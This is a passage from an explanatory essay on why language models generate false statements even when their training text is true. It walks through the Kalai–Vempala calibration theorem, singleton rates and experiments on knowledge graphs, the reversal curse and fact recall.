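In a third task, the models named the wrong college for a US senator. For the Llama models, the text that Ravichander and colleagues searched often included a Wikipedia article with the right college. False data may have contributed to some of these errors too, because training data can contain both the right fact and a wrong one.

Averaging these results would not give an overall rate, because Ravichander and colleagues designed several of the tasks to provoke errors, and nobody knows how often similar questions come up in ordinary use. Finding a false statement in the training text also does not prove that it caused the answer. Proving that would take an experiment like the replacement test, and Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

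## Why error-free training data would not prevent fabrication

Nobody can run the replacement test on a commercial model, but it is possible to assume that the training text is true and work out mathematically what follows. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts true text well will still generate false statements at or above a minimum rate. Their proof covered only text generated without a question and left out answers such as "I don't know". A 2025 preprint from OpenAI extended the argument to include questions and such answers, and Kalai and colleagues published the extended version in *Nature* in April 2026.

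### A good prediction can be a false statement

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because it had good reviews. If somebody is typing this on a phone, a program that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is working well. If the same program writes such sentences by itself, it will combine plausible people, foods, places and days, and nearly all the combinations will be false, because those lunches never took place. The program uses the same probabilities in both cases, and they are good predictions.

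The proof concerns facts like this one, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary because nobody can work them out from other facts. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to get an inequality such as 572 < 120,523 wrong. Arbitrary facts also have far more false versions than true ones. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible birthdays for each person are wrong.

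They assume that every document in the training text is true and states at most one such fact, and that the documents are independent samples from the same source. Even a huge training text is finite, so it will lack some true facts by chance.

A model can lack facts without making errors. OpenAI points out that a program that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites a random document from its error-free training text. But both predict new text very badly, and pretraining rewards prediction. The proof depends on this conflict between avoiding errors and predicting text well.

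### How training matches probabilities to the text

Pretraining minimizes the average of the penalty described earlier, which is called the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = average of −ln p̂(x), over texts x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution the training text comes from, p̂ ("p-hat") is the model's distribution, and x is a whole text. The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p, for the same reason that the best probability for the painter's birth year was the share of pages that gave that year. The reciting program gives zero probability to every true text it has not seen, so its loss is infinite as soon as one appears.

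No real model matches p exactly, but the proof needs only a rough match. Choose a threshold, and let T be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Then compare how often the model's own output falls in T with how often text from the original source does:

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

If the model's output falls in T 50% of the time and the source text does so 60% of the time, δ is 0.1. Multiplying every probability in T by 1.5, then scaling all the probabilities down so that they add up to one, raises T's probability to 0.75/1.25, or 60%. This matches the source and lowers the loss by about 0.02.

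The same adjustment helps whenever δ is not zero. If s is the number by which the probabilities in T are multiplied, the loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s × p̂(T))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which has size δ. If the slope is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small after pretraining, provided the model is flexible enough to make roughly this kind of adjustment.

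The proof relies on δ being small, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. Even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet this condition, because its δ would be zero at the threshold used in the proof. Anyone who can compute a model's probabilities can estimate its δ by counting how many training texts and how many of the model's own texts have probabilities above the threshold.

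### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. The easier task is like a quiz in which a player labels each item valid or invalid. Half the items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are plausible false statements, each equally likely to be drawn.

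Any language model can be used to classify items as valid or invalid. An item is labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and invalid otherwise. A model can easily reject the misspelt greeting "Greatings", one of OpenAI's examples, because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a stranger's true birthday from a false one.

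The theorem connects the model's score on this quiz with the errors in its own writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| the number of plausible false ones.
- δ is the mismatch defined above, with the threshold set at 1/|E|.

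The proof deals separately with false statements that the rule accepts and true ones that it rejects. Half the quiz is spread evenly over |E| false statements, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. The rule accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the quiz.

Now suppose the rejected true statements make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the quiz. Because the mismatch is only δ, the model must assign a total probability of at least b − δ to the statements that the rule rejects. True statements account for little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to false statements. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

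An invented example illustrates the theorem. A town has 100 residents, and its newspaper mentions their birthdays equally often, but the training text contains only 80 of them. A model has memorized those 80 and gives each a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 residents (365 dates for each), so each statement gets a probability of 1/36,500. There are 100 true birthday statements about the town and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The 7,300 statements all have probabilities just below it, so the rule rejects them, including the 20 that are true.

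Those twenty make up 10% of the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.1. The 80 accepted statements make up 80% of both the model's output and the source text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because 7,280 of the 7,300 statements that make up the other 20% of the output are false.

A program that recites the 80 known birthdays makes no errors, but it gives them a total probability of 100%, while the newspaper gives them 80%. This mismatch makes δ 0.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

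A program that picked entire sentences at once would face the same minimum error rate as one that writes a word at a time, because, as OpenAI notes, any distribution over whole texts can also be written as a series of next-word probabilities. In practice, a bad early word choice may well add errors beyond that minimum. In the PGGB example, choosing "Polynomial" first made the right answer almost impossible to reach.

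### Counting the facts that appear once

The share of missing facts was known in the invented town, but for real text it has to be estimated. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates it using only the facts that are present.

Suppose a training text consists of ten newspaper notices, each giving somebody's birthday. Three give Ada's, three Ben's, two Chloe's, one Dev's and one Ema's. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next notice will be about someone new as the share of notices about people mentioned only once. Here that is 2/10, or 20%.

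To see why, we can set aside each of the ten notices in turn and check whether the other nine contain the same birthday. They do for Ada, Ben and Chloe but not for Dev and Ema, so two of the ten notices contain a birthday that the other nine don't. With ten notices the estimate is very rough, but its typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, and Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact estimate. It is a share of training examples, not of people, so in the example it is 20% even though two of the five people (40%) appear only once. A notice saying that nobody knows Farid's birthday would count towards the total number of examples but not as a singleton.

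Missing facts lead to errors in the quiz. A missing birthday had no influence on training, so the model would be exactly the same if the correct date were drawn at random after training finished. Its labels for that person's dates can therefore be no better than chance. A rule that rejects every date misses the true one, which carries half the weight in the quiz, and a rule that accepts every date lets in all the false ones, which carry the other half. Accepting only some of the dates gives the same error on average. So err_iiv is at least about half the share of missing facts, and the factor of two in the theorem brings the bound back up to about the whole share.

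### The minimum for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that any training method, given N true examples, will with a probability of at least 99% produce a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation in the sampling.

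Take birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The rest depends on N:

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate | Achievable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (below zero) | 0.329 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated learner that does about as well as possible. It memorizes every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks a date at random. With a hundred million examples, the best calibrated model must therefore have an error rate between about 18% and 20%.

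The minimum rises with N because the proof's allowance for chance shrinks, not because more data makes a model worse. More text would help if it lowered the singleton rate, but it may not. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data the share of items appearing exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, and a newspaper may print an obituary only once.

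The ideal learner in the theorem gets every singleton right. It makes errors only on birthdays it never saw, and the number of singletons is used to estimate how many of those there are. A real model that also forgets facts it has seen once or twice will make more errors than the ideal learner. Consistent with this, Ravichander and colleagues found cases in which a model gave a false answer even though its training text contained the right one.

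The 20% figure also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. A user will see far fewer errors when asking only about celebrities, and far more when researching local obituaries. Nearly all capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate the theorem implies. This is consistent with how rarely models get capitals wrong.

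### When the model does not suit the task

A model can also fail on facts that do follow a pattern, if its design cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare this to separating the points inside a circle from those outside it with one straight line. More points won't help, because no straight line can separate the two groups.

Their example from language is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" and "his mind", but the model uses only the words "out of", so it must give the possible endings the same probabilities in both cases. If the prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Training it only on correct English would not change this. A model that used more of the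 preceding words could tell the prompts apart, but the amount of training text it needs grows exponentially with the number of words it uses.

Letter counting shows a similar problem in modern systems. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and when OpenAI put the same question to Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the answers went as high as 6 and 7. This is probably because the models process text as tokens rather than letters. DEEPSEEK may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model processes each token as a single unit, so it has to have learned the token's spelling like any other fact.

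DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, got the same question right. It spelled out the word, checked whether each letter was a D, and counted one. OpenAI argues that if R1 and V3 had similar training text, the difference must lie in the models. The similarity is an assumption, and R1 also had further training in reasoning. Such questions may also be rare in the training text, which OpenAI accepts may have contributed to the mistake. But V3 had everything it needed in the question, so false training data is a poor explanation for its mistake.

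Writing out the letters fixes miscounting, but reasoning cannot reveal the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. OpenAI also discusses problems that are too hard for any practical computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message. The answer follows from a rule, but the model cannot carry out the calculation, so "I don't know" is the only safe reply.

### Base models and abstention

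Kalai and Vempala's result applies to models with a small calibration error, δ. Pretraining reduces δ, but developers can let it rise again afterwards. OpenAI therefore describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Some readers have taken the "must" in the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper to mean that fabrication is unavoidable, but Kalai and Vempala warn against this reading.

In the invented town, a developer could train the model further so that it moves the whole 20% from its guesses to "I don't know". The system would then be a better source of birthdays, because it would never give a false one. But if the newspaper never writes "I don't know", the system would have a δ of 0.2 and would predict the newspaper less accurately than before. How well this training works depends on how developers reward and score answers, which is separate from the proof.

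Adding many "I don't know" sentences to the pretraining text would not remove the minimum rate of fabrication in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which already allows for such sentences. A base model learns to abstain on a question about as often as its training text does. But people who write "I don't know when she was born" are describing gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

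### How well real facts fit the proof

The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but few real facts are that random. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits will guess right more often. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker minimum fabrication rate for facts with moderate patterns, but their result guarantees no minimum when facts are highly predictable. One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins had a sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has been to Salumeria, and a model could state the second fact without ever having read it. Kalai and Vempala concede that such complications, or documents with several facts each, might make the true minimum lower than the one their formula gives.

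Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Real training text contains falsehoods, users ask questions unlike those in the training text, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. The theorem ignores all three, and Kalai and colleagues expect each of them to add errors. The figure of 20% for birthdays is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, and not as a forecast for any particular system. (Researchers have since tested the relationship on small models with controlled training data.)

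However, the simplifications don't weaken the case against the converse claim, because the proof describes a class of counterexamples in which every training sentence is true and some of the output is still false. The proof cannot show how common these cases are in practice, so most false statements could still come from bad data.

### Giving up calibration does not help by itself

A badly calibrated model can fabricate as often as a calibrated one. In the invented town, suppose the model picks one date for each of the twenty missing residents and gives it the full 1%. Its δ is now 0.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. But each guess still has only one chance in 365 of being right, so the model makes as many errors on average as before.

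Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, generalize this observation. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. When the training text is entirely true, a model that never innovates cannot fabricate. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly give some probability to false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

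For the proof, let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of statements that do not appear in the training text. The unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. Any unseen statement the model generates is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to one when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The model cannot improve its chances by spreading its guesses over many statements or concentrating them on a few.

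A further theorem shows that if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the model's new statements will be false. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's original formulas, this result does not weaken as the training text grows, so more text would not solve the problem as long as the model kept making new claims of this kind.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Chatbots constantly write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and many of these are true because they rephrase something in that text or follow from a rule. Das and Srivastava also point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework does not define truth by meaning. It defines facts as the statements that belong to the source from which the training text was drawn, so a true sentence that would never appear in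 that source counts as a hallucination.

Researchers tested the idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new sentences closely tracked the rate of bad ones. But the judges decided only whether each sentence could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment provides little evidence about fabricated facts.

### Invented references

The theory does not easily explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases, and chatbots have become notorious for inventing academic papers. But authors want people to find their work, and a typical paper appears on its author's web page and CV, in publication indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Few references should therefore be singletons, so the guaranteed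 minimum rate of fabrication for them should be low. Kalai points out this mismatch himself in *When calibration goes awry*, the summary of a talk on the proof.

Kalai and Vempala, like Kalai and colleagues, reply that the theorem sets only a minimum rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it. The extra errors must have another cause, and they suggest that the model represents references badly. Its limited number of parameters must encode millions of titles as well as grammar, arithmetic and every other kind of fact.

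This reply is logically sound, but it means that the singleton argument does not explain a very prominent example. The low singleton rate is also inferred from academic habits, and neither paper reports a count. Full references may appear less often than assumed, since many mentions give only an author and a year. Some users also ask for a paper that supports a particular claim when no such paper exists, and no count of publications would capture that kind of missing fact.

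If limited capacity causes fabrication, "garbage in, garbage out" still doesn't explain it well. Kalai and Vempala note that letting a model consult a database can help even if the database contains only the model's own training text. In that case, the text contained the right reference, but the model didn't store it accurately.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published *Hallucination is Inevitable* in 2024. Das and Srivastava class the paper as a result in computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot calculate. A common form of argument in that field starts with two numbered lists, one of all the question-answering programs of a certain type and one of questions. We then imagine a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from program 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from program 2's, and so on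 down the list. In that world, every program gets at least one question wrong, no matter how its developers trained it.

OpenAI offers a counterexample to the claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program could look up answers to some questions in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, work out sums such as 3 + 8 with a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate as long as the database was correct.

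The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. One uses a numbered list of programs to show that no program on the list can answer every question correctly. If "I don't know" counts as a failure to answer correctly, the database program fails on nearly every question. If it counts as an abstention, the program makes no errors, and the list argument doesn't show that it must make any. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an honest "I don't know" is a hallucination, and for someone worried about being misled, it clearly isn't.

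The database program shows that a program can avoid fabrication, but nobody would want it as a product. It avoids fabrication by making no new claims except in arithmetic, where a rule guarantees that they are right. This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's result. People use language models because the models can answer questions that nobody has entered in a database, and the difficulty is keeping some of that ability without the false answers.

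### Breadth against validity

Another branch of theory studies this difficulty without probabilities or calibration. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) asked whether a program that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, and never learns which of its outputs are wrong, can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Earlier work had shown that such a program cannot, in general, identify the language, but Das and Srivastava report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved it can still learn to produce valid strings.

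Suppose a program is given the examples 2, 4, 8 and 16 and must name more members of the set they came from, which is either the even numbers or the powers of two. If it gives only powers of two, such as 32 and 64, it will never make an error, because those numbers belong to both sets. But if the set is the even numbers, it will leave out 6, 10, 12 and most of the others. A program that tries 6 covers more of the even numbers but makes an error if the set is the powers of two. More examples may not show which set is correct, because every power of two is also even, so no valid example can rule out the even numbers.

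OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between consistency (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (producing the full variety of valid output). It credits Kleinberg and Mullainathan and a later paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) with showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output. Leaving out valid output is called mode collapse. Every training example in this setting is correct, so again the invalid output does not come from bad data.

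Nobody tells the bolder program that 6 is wrong. That single correction would rule out the even numbers, which no quantity of valid examples could do. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback might let a model keep making new statements while fabricating less. Pretraining on true text doesn't provide this feedback, but post-training can.

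## Experiments with training data known to be true

The proofs in the last section assume idealized learners, so they don't show how actual models behave. As a practical substitute for the replacement test, researchers can train a model on text whose contents they know completely and compare its statements with that text.

### Training on a list of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models only on facts from Google's knowledge graph. The graph stores each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. They wrote each triple out as a short string. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the smallest training set held about 6.5 million triples. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and had it fill in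 the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the resulting triple was not in the training set.

This way of scoring rules out copied errors. If the graph has a person's birth date wrong and the model repeats it, the answer matches the training set and counts as correct. So whenever a model got a fact from its training set wrong, its training data had contained the correct answer and no conflicting one.

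At the standard temperature, the largest model, trained the longest on the smallest set, did this for about 5% of the facts it had seen. This refutes the strict version of the converse claim. On facts kept out of training, every model had an error rate of at least 50%.

Getting down to 5% took a lot of training. The models needed 20 or more passes through their training text to approach their lowest error rate, whereas developers usually train a model on its text only once or a few times. Each triple appears only once per pass, but a well-known fact appears in many web documents, so a model has many chances to learn it in a single pass. The triples also have little in common, so learning the tracks on one album doesn't help a model learn those on the next. Unlike the ideal learner in the birthday theorem, these models clearly did not remember everything they had read once.

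With the extra passes, errors on seen facts generally kept falling, but errors on unseen facts eventually began to rise. Hron and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on other examples. The best models were also about ten times larger than a standard rule recommends for that amount of text, so even this imperfect recall took a lot of compute.

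A model of a given size got a larger share of true triples wrong when it had ten times as many to learn in the same number of passes. With ordinary text, more data usually improves a model's predictions. Hron and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because ordinary text repeats the same facts and phrases, whereas each new triple is one more thing to store. "Garbage in, garbage out" would hardly lead one to expect this result, since the added triples were all true.

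They also trained separate programs to detect the wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the detectors had more trouble picking out those that remained, as measured by a score that combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of errors that set one off. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because if a model errs 5% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time.

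### Changing how many facts appear once

In the knowledge graph experiment, every fact was equally frequent. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (published in *PNAS* in February 2026), Miao and Kearns (2025) instead varied the frequencies to test the predicted link between fabrication and the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

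A bigram model can fabricate by joining pieces of true statements. For example, its training data might have correct entries for *Arrival* (2016) and *Dune: Part Two* (2024), both listed as science fiction. After writing "science fiction", the model can no longer take the title into account, so it may give *Dune: Part Two* the year 2016.

When almost every entry appeared several times, the models fabricated almost nothing. When every entry appeared once, about half of what they generated was false. Between these extremes, the fabrication rate rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate, the share of entries that appeared once. The theorem's minimum is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a fabrication rate of 50% when every entry is a singleton fits the theorem only if miscalibration was at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the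 singleton rate, but the exact relationship changed with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

The straight line has another possible explanation. If most entries in a sample of 10,000 are repeats, the sample covers fewer films, and a bigram model has fewer pieces to mix up. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the singletons.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately repeated a few examples. Counting about 6% of the entries twice halved the bigram models' fabrication rate in some cases. Counting all of them twice changed nothing, because the proportions stayed the same. They also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on biographies of invented people. In the smallest, T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training cut fabrication by about 40%.

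Repeating some biographies in the training data made the model overconfident about them, so it wrote more about people it had learned well and less about those it had not. This increased its miscalibration, which lowered the theorem's guaranteed minimum rate of fabrication. The output improved even though the repetition corrected no falsehoods, added no new facts, and made the data worse by the usual standard of developers, who normally remove duplicates from training text as a defect.

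The 40% figure comes from T5-small, which, unlike most chatbots, has a separate component for reading its input. GPT-2, whose design is closer to theirs, fabricated only 8–10% less, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition at the end made it fabricate more. The 40% figure also measures only what a model writes when it isn't given a subject. When T5-small had to complete a statement about a particular person, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained with the repetition may also keep returning to the repeated facts.

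The paper lists its two reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, so Kalai and Vempala reviewed a test of their own theory. The paper also thanks them for discussions. Confirmation by a group with no connection to the theory would be stronger evidence, though this is no reason to think the results are wrong.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, varied the singleton rate in the training data of much larger models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on a materials database to propose a chemical formula that fits a described structure and set of properties. They counted a combination of elements as a singleton if it appeared once. This is looser than counting single facts, because the same elements can form different materials (hydrogen and oxygen make both water and hydrogen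 peroxide). As the share of singletons rose, the 20-billion-parameter model fabricated more, as the theory predicts, but it also found more of the materials they had kept out of its training data.

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by adding a middle category to Kalai and Vempala's theory for unseen statements that are plausible but unsettled. If a quarter of the candidates a model proposes from this category are true, it will make one discovery for every three fabrications. Any method that stops it from proposing candidates will remove both. Consistent with this, when they trained the model on the same data three or five times over, extra singletons no longer led to extra discoveries. When the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, discoveries also kept rising with the singleton rate, so variety alone does not explain them. The count of fabrications may be too high, because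 a proposal is marked correct only if it matches the recorded formula exactly, and another compound might also fit the description.

### How a model learns a fact

Most of these experiments measure finished models. But in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues followed a model with 44 million parameters throughout its training on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model with wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a sentence from its training data.

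The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which universities and employers were common. Its performance then plateaued at exactly the level achievable by guessing optimally from those frequencies, without any information about individuals. It began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

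During the plateau, the model was learning to look facts up. To predict where somebody studied, it has to use a mechanism called attention to draw on the person's name, which may be many words back. Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the plateau disappeared. They conclude that a model does not retain the individual facts it is trained on before the plateau ends, even if those facts are true.

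They also tested the model on people who were not in its training data. The best prediction for these people was to give each possible answer a probability that matched how common it was. But as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the unfamiliar people, though it was less confident about them than about people in its training data. This is worse than the theorem requires, since a calibrated model would make many wrong guesses but would not strongly favour any of them.

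Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, it had lost much of its knowledge of the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that it could still look facts up but that the new facts had damaged the stored ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. The new biographies were as accurate as the old ones, so true data caused errors about facts the model had previously got right.

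### The reversal curse

A model may also learn a fact but be able to use it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 wordings of each. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. For other facts, which had the name first in training, the model could not produce the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

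GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and later training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such later training, showed the same pattern.

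A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily work out "B is A", so the problem is not one of logic. The more likely cause is next-token prediction. A sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the model to predict the name from the title, but not the title from the name. Not every sentence can be reversed, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, so a fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as parent and child.

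Changing the training task can help even if the facts stay the same. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned then raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also got much better results by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. They argue that collecting more web text would not be enough, because most facts would still be rare.

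But a model that can answer in both directions may still not store the fact as a single record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of such models and found signs that they store the forward and reverse versions separately.

The effect is much smaller in recent large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on facts from Wikipedia. It could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the article's order, and 74% when the question reversed it. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of facts, because other pages often state a Wikipedia fact in the reverse order, while each invented fact that Berglund and colleagues tested appeared in only one order.

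### Seen, stored and recalled

A model can therefore give a false answer for three reasons. The fact may never have appeared in the training text, the model may have seen it but not stored it in its parameters, or the model may have stored it but fail to recall it when asked. The knowledge graph experiment shows that a model can see a fact in training and still get it wrong, but it doesn't show whether storage or recall failed.

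Calderon and colleagues designed a test to distinguish whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it, and applied it to 2,150 facts and 13 models. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model has stored this, they give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then either have it continue the text or ask it a question. The model passes if it is right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. To show that it can recall the fact, it has to pass four questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two asking for the band.

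By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Yet frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Partial answers and refusals made up less than 5% of responses, so most of these failures were false answers. The prompts asked for a short answer and nothing else, which does little to encourage answers such as "I don't know". For most of these failures, the training text must have supplied the correct answer, because the model could reproduce it in another setting.

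Larger models improve more at storing facts than at recalling them. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Rarity hurts recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

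One objection is that the model may have guessed the fact from the passage instead of storing it. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that nobody could guess this way. They also found that reasoning let reasoning models produce 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the facts needed several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models recall facts they had already stored.

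*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) adds evidence by another method, supplying the first token of the right answer when models with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed a question. This fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, but only 27–34% of the others. A first token is a strong hint that will make some guesses right, but that alone would not explain why it helps most on the questions that reasoning can also fix.

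These results revise the usual explanation of errors about rare facts, that the model never learned those facts. But even an unpopular Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a local obituary, so the 95–98% figure doesn't apply to birthdays that appear on the web once or not at all.

### From small models to large ones

Using small models and invented facts makes it easier to know what a model has read. *The Future of Facts* (2026) explains that it is hard to estimate how often a particular fact occurs in a modern training text, even with full access to that text. The paper therefore uses made-up facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, which a model could not have read anywhere else.

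Even a model with 44 million parameters can be a counterexample to "good input gives good output", but the percentages from these experiments are much less likely to carry over to other models. Hron and colleagues note that their triples lack the repetition and ambiguity of ordinary text, and that larger models might fabricate much less about unseen facts. In the tests on Gemma 3, the balance between failing to store facts and failing to recall them also changed with model size.

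No one appears to have trained a frontier model entirely on verified text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, reports the closest experiment using ordinary prose. PleIAs trained models with up to 13 billion parameters mainly on questions and answers that other language models had written from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and did not train them on the open web. When PleIAs asked the 600-million-parameter model about 500 subjects from those articles, the source article supported 42% of its claims, contradicted 11%, and did not settle the rest. The largest model did only slightly better, with 10% contradicted.

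OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token as the largest PleIAs model, did no worse. The articles contradicted 7% of its claims. But OLMoE was trained on about a hundred times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clean data.

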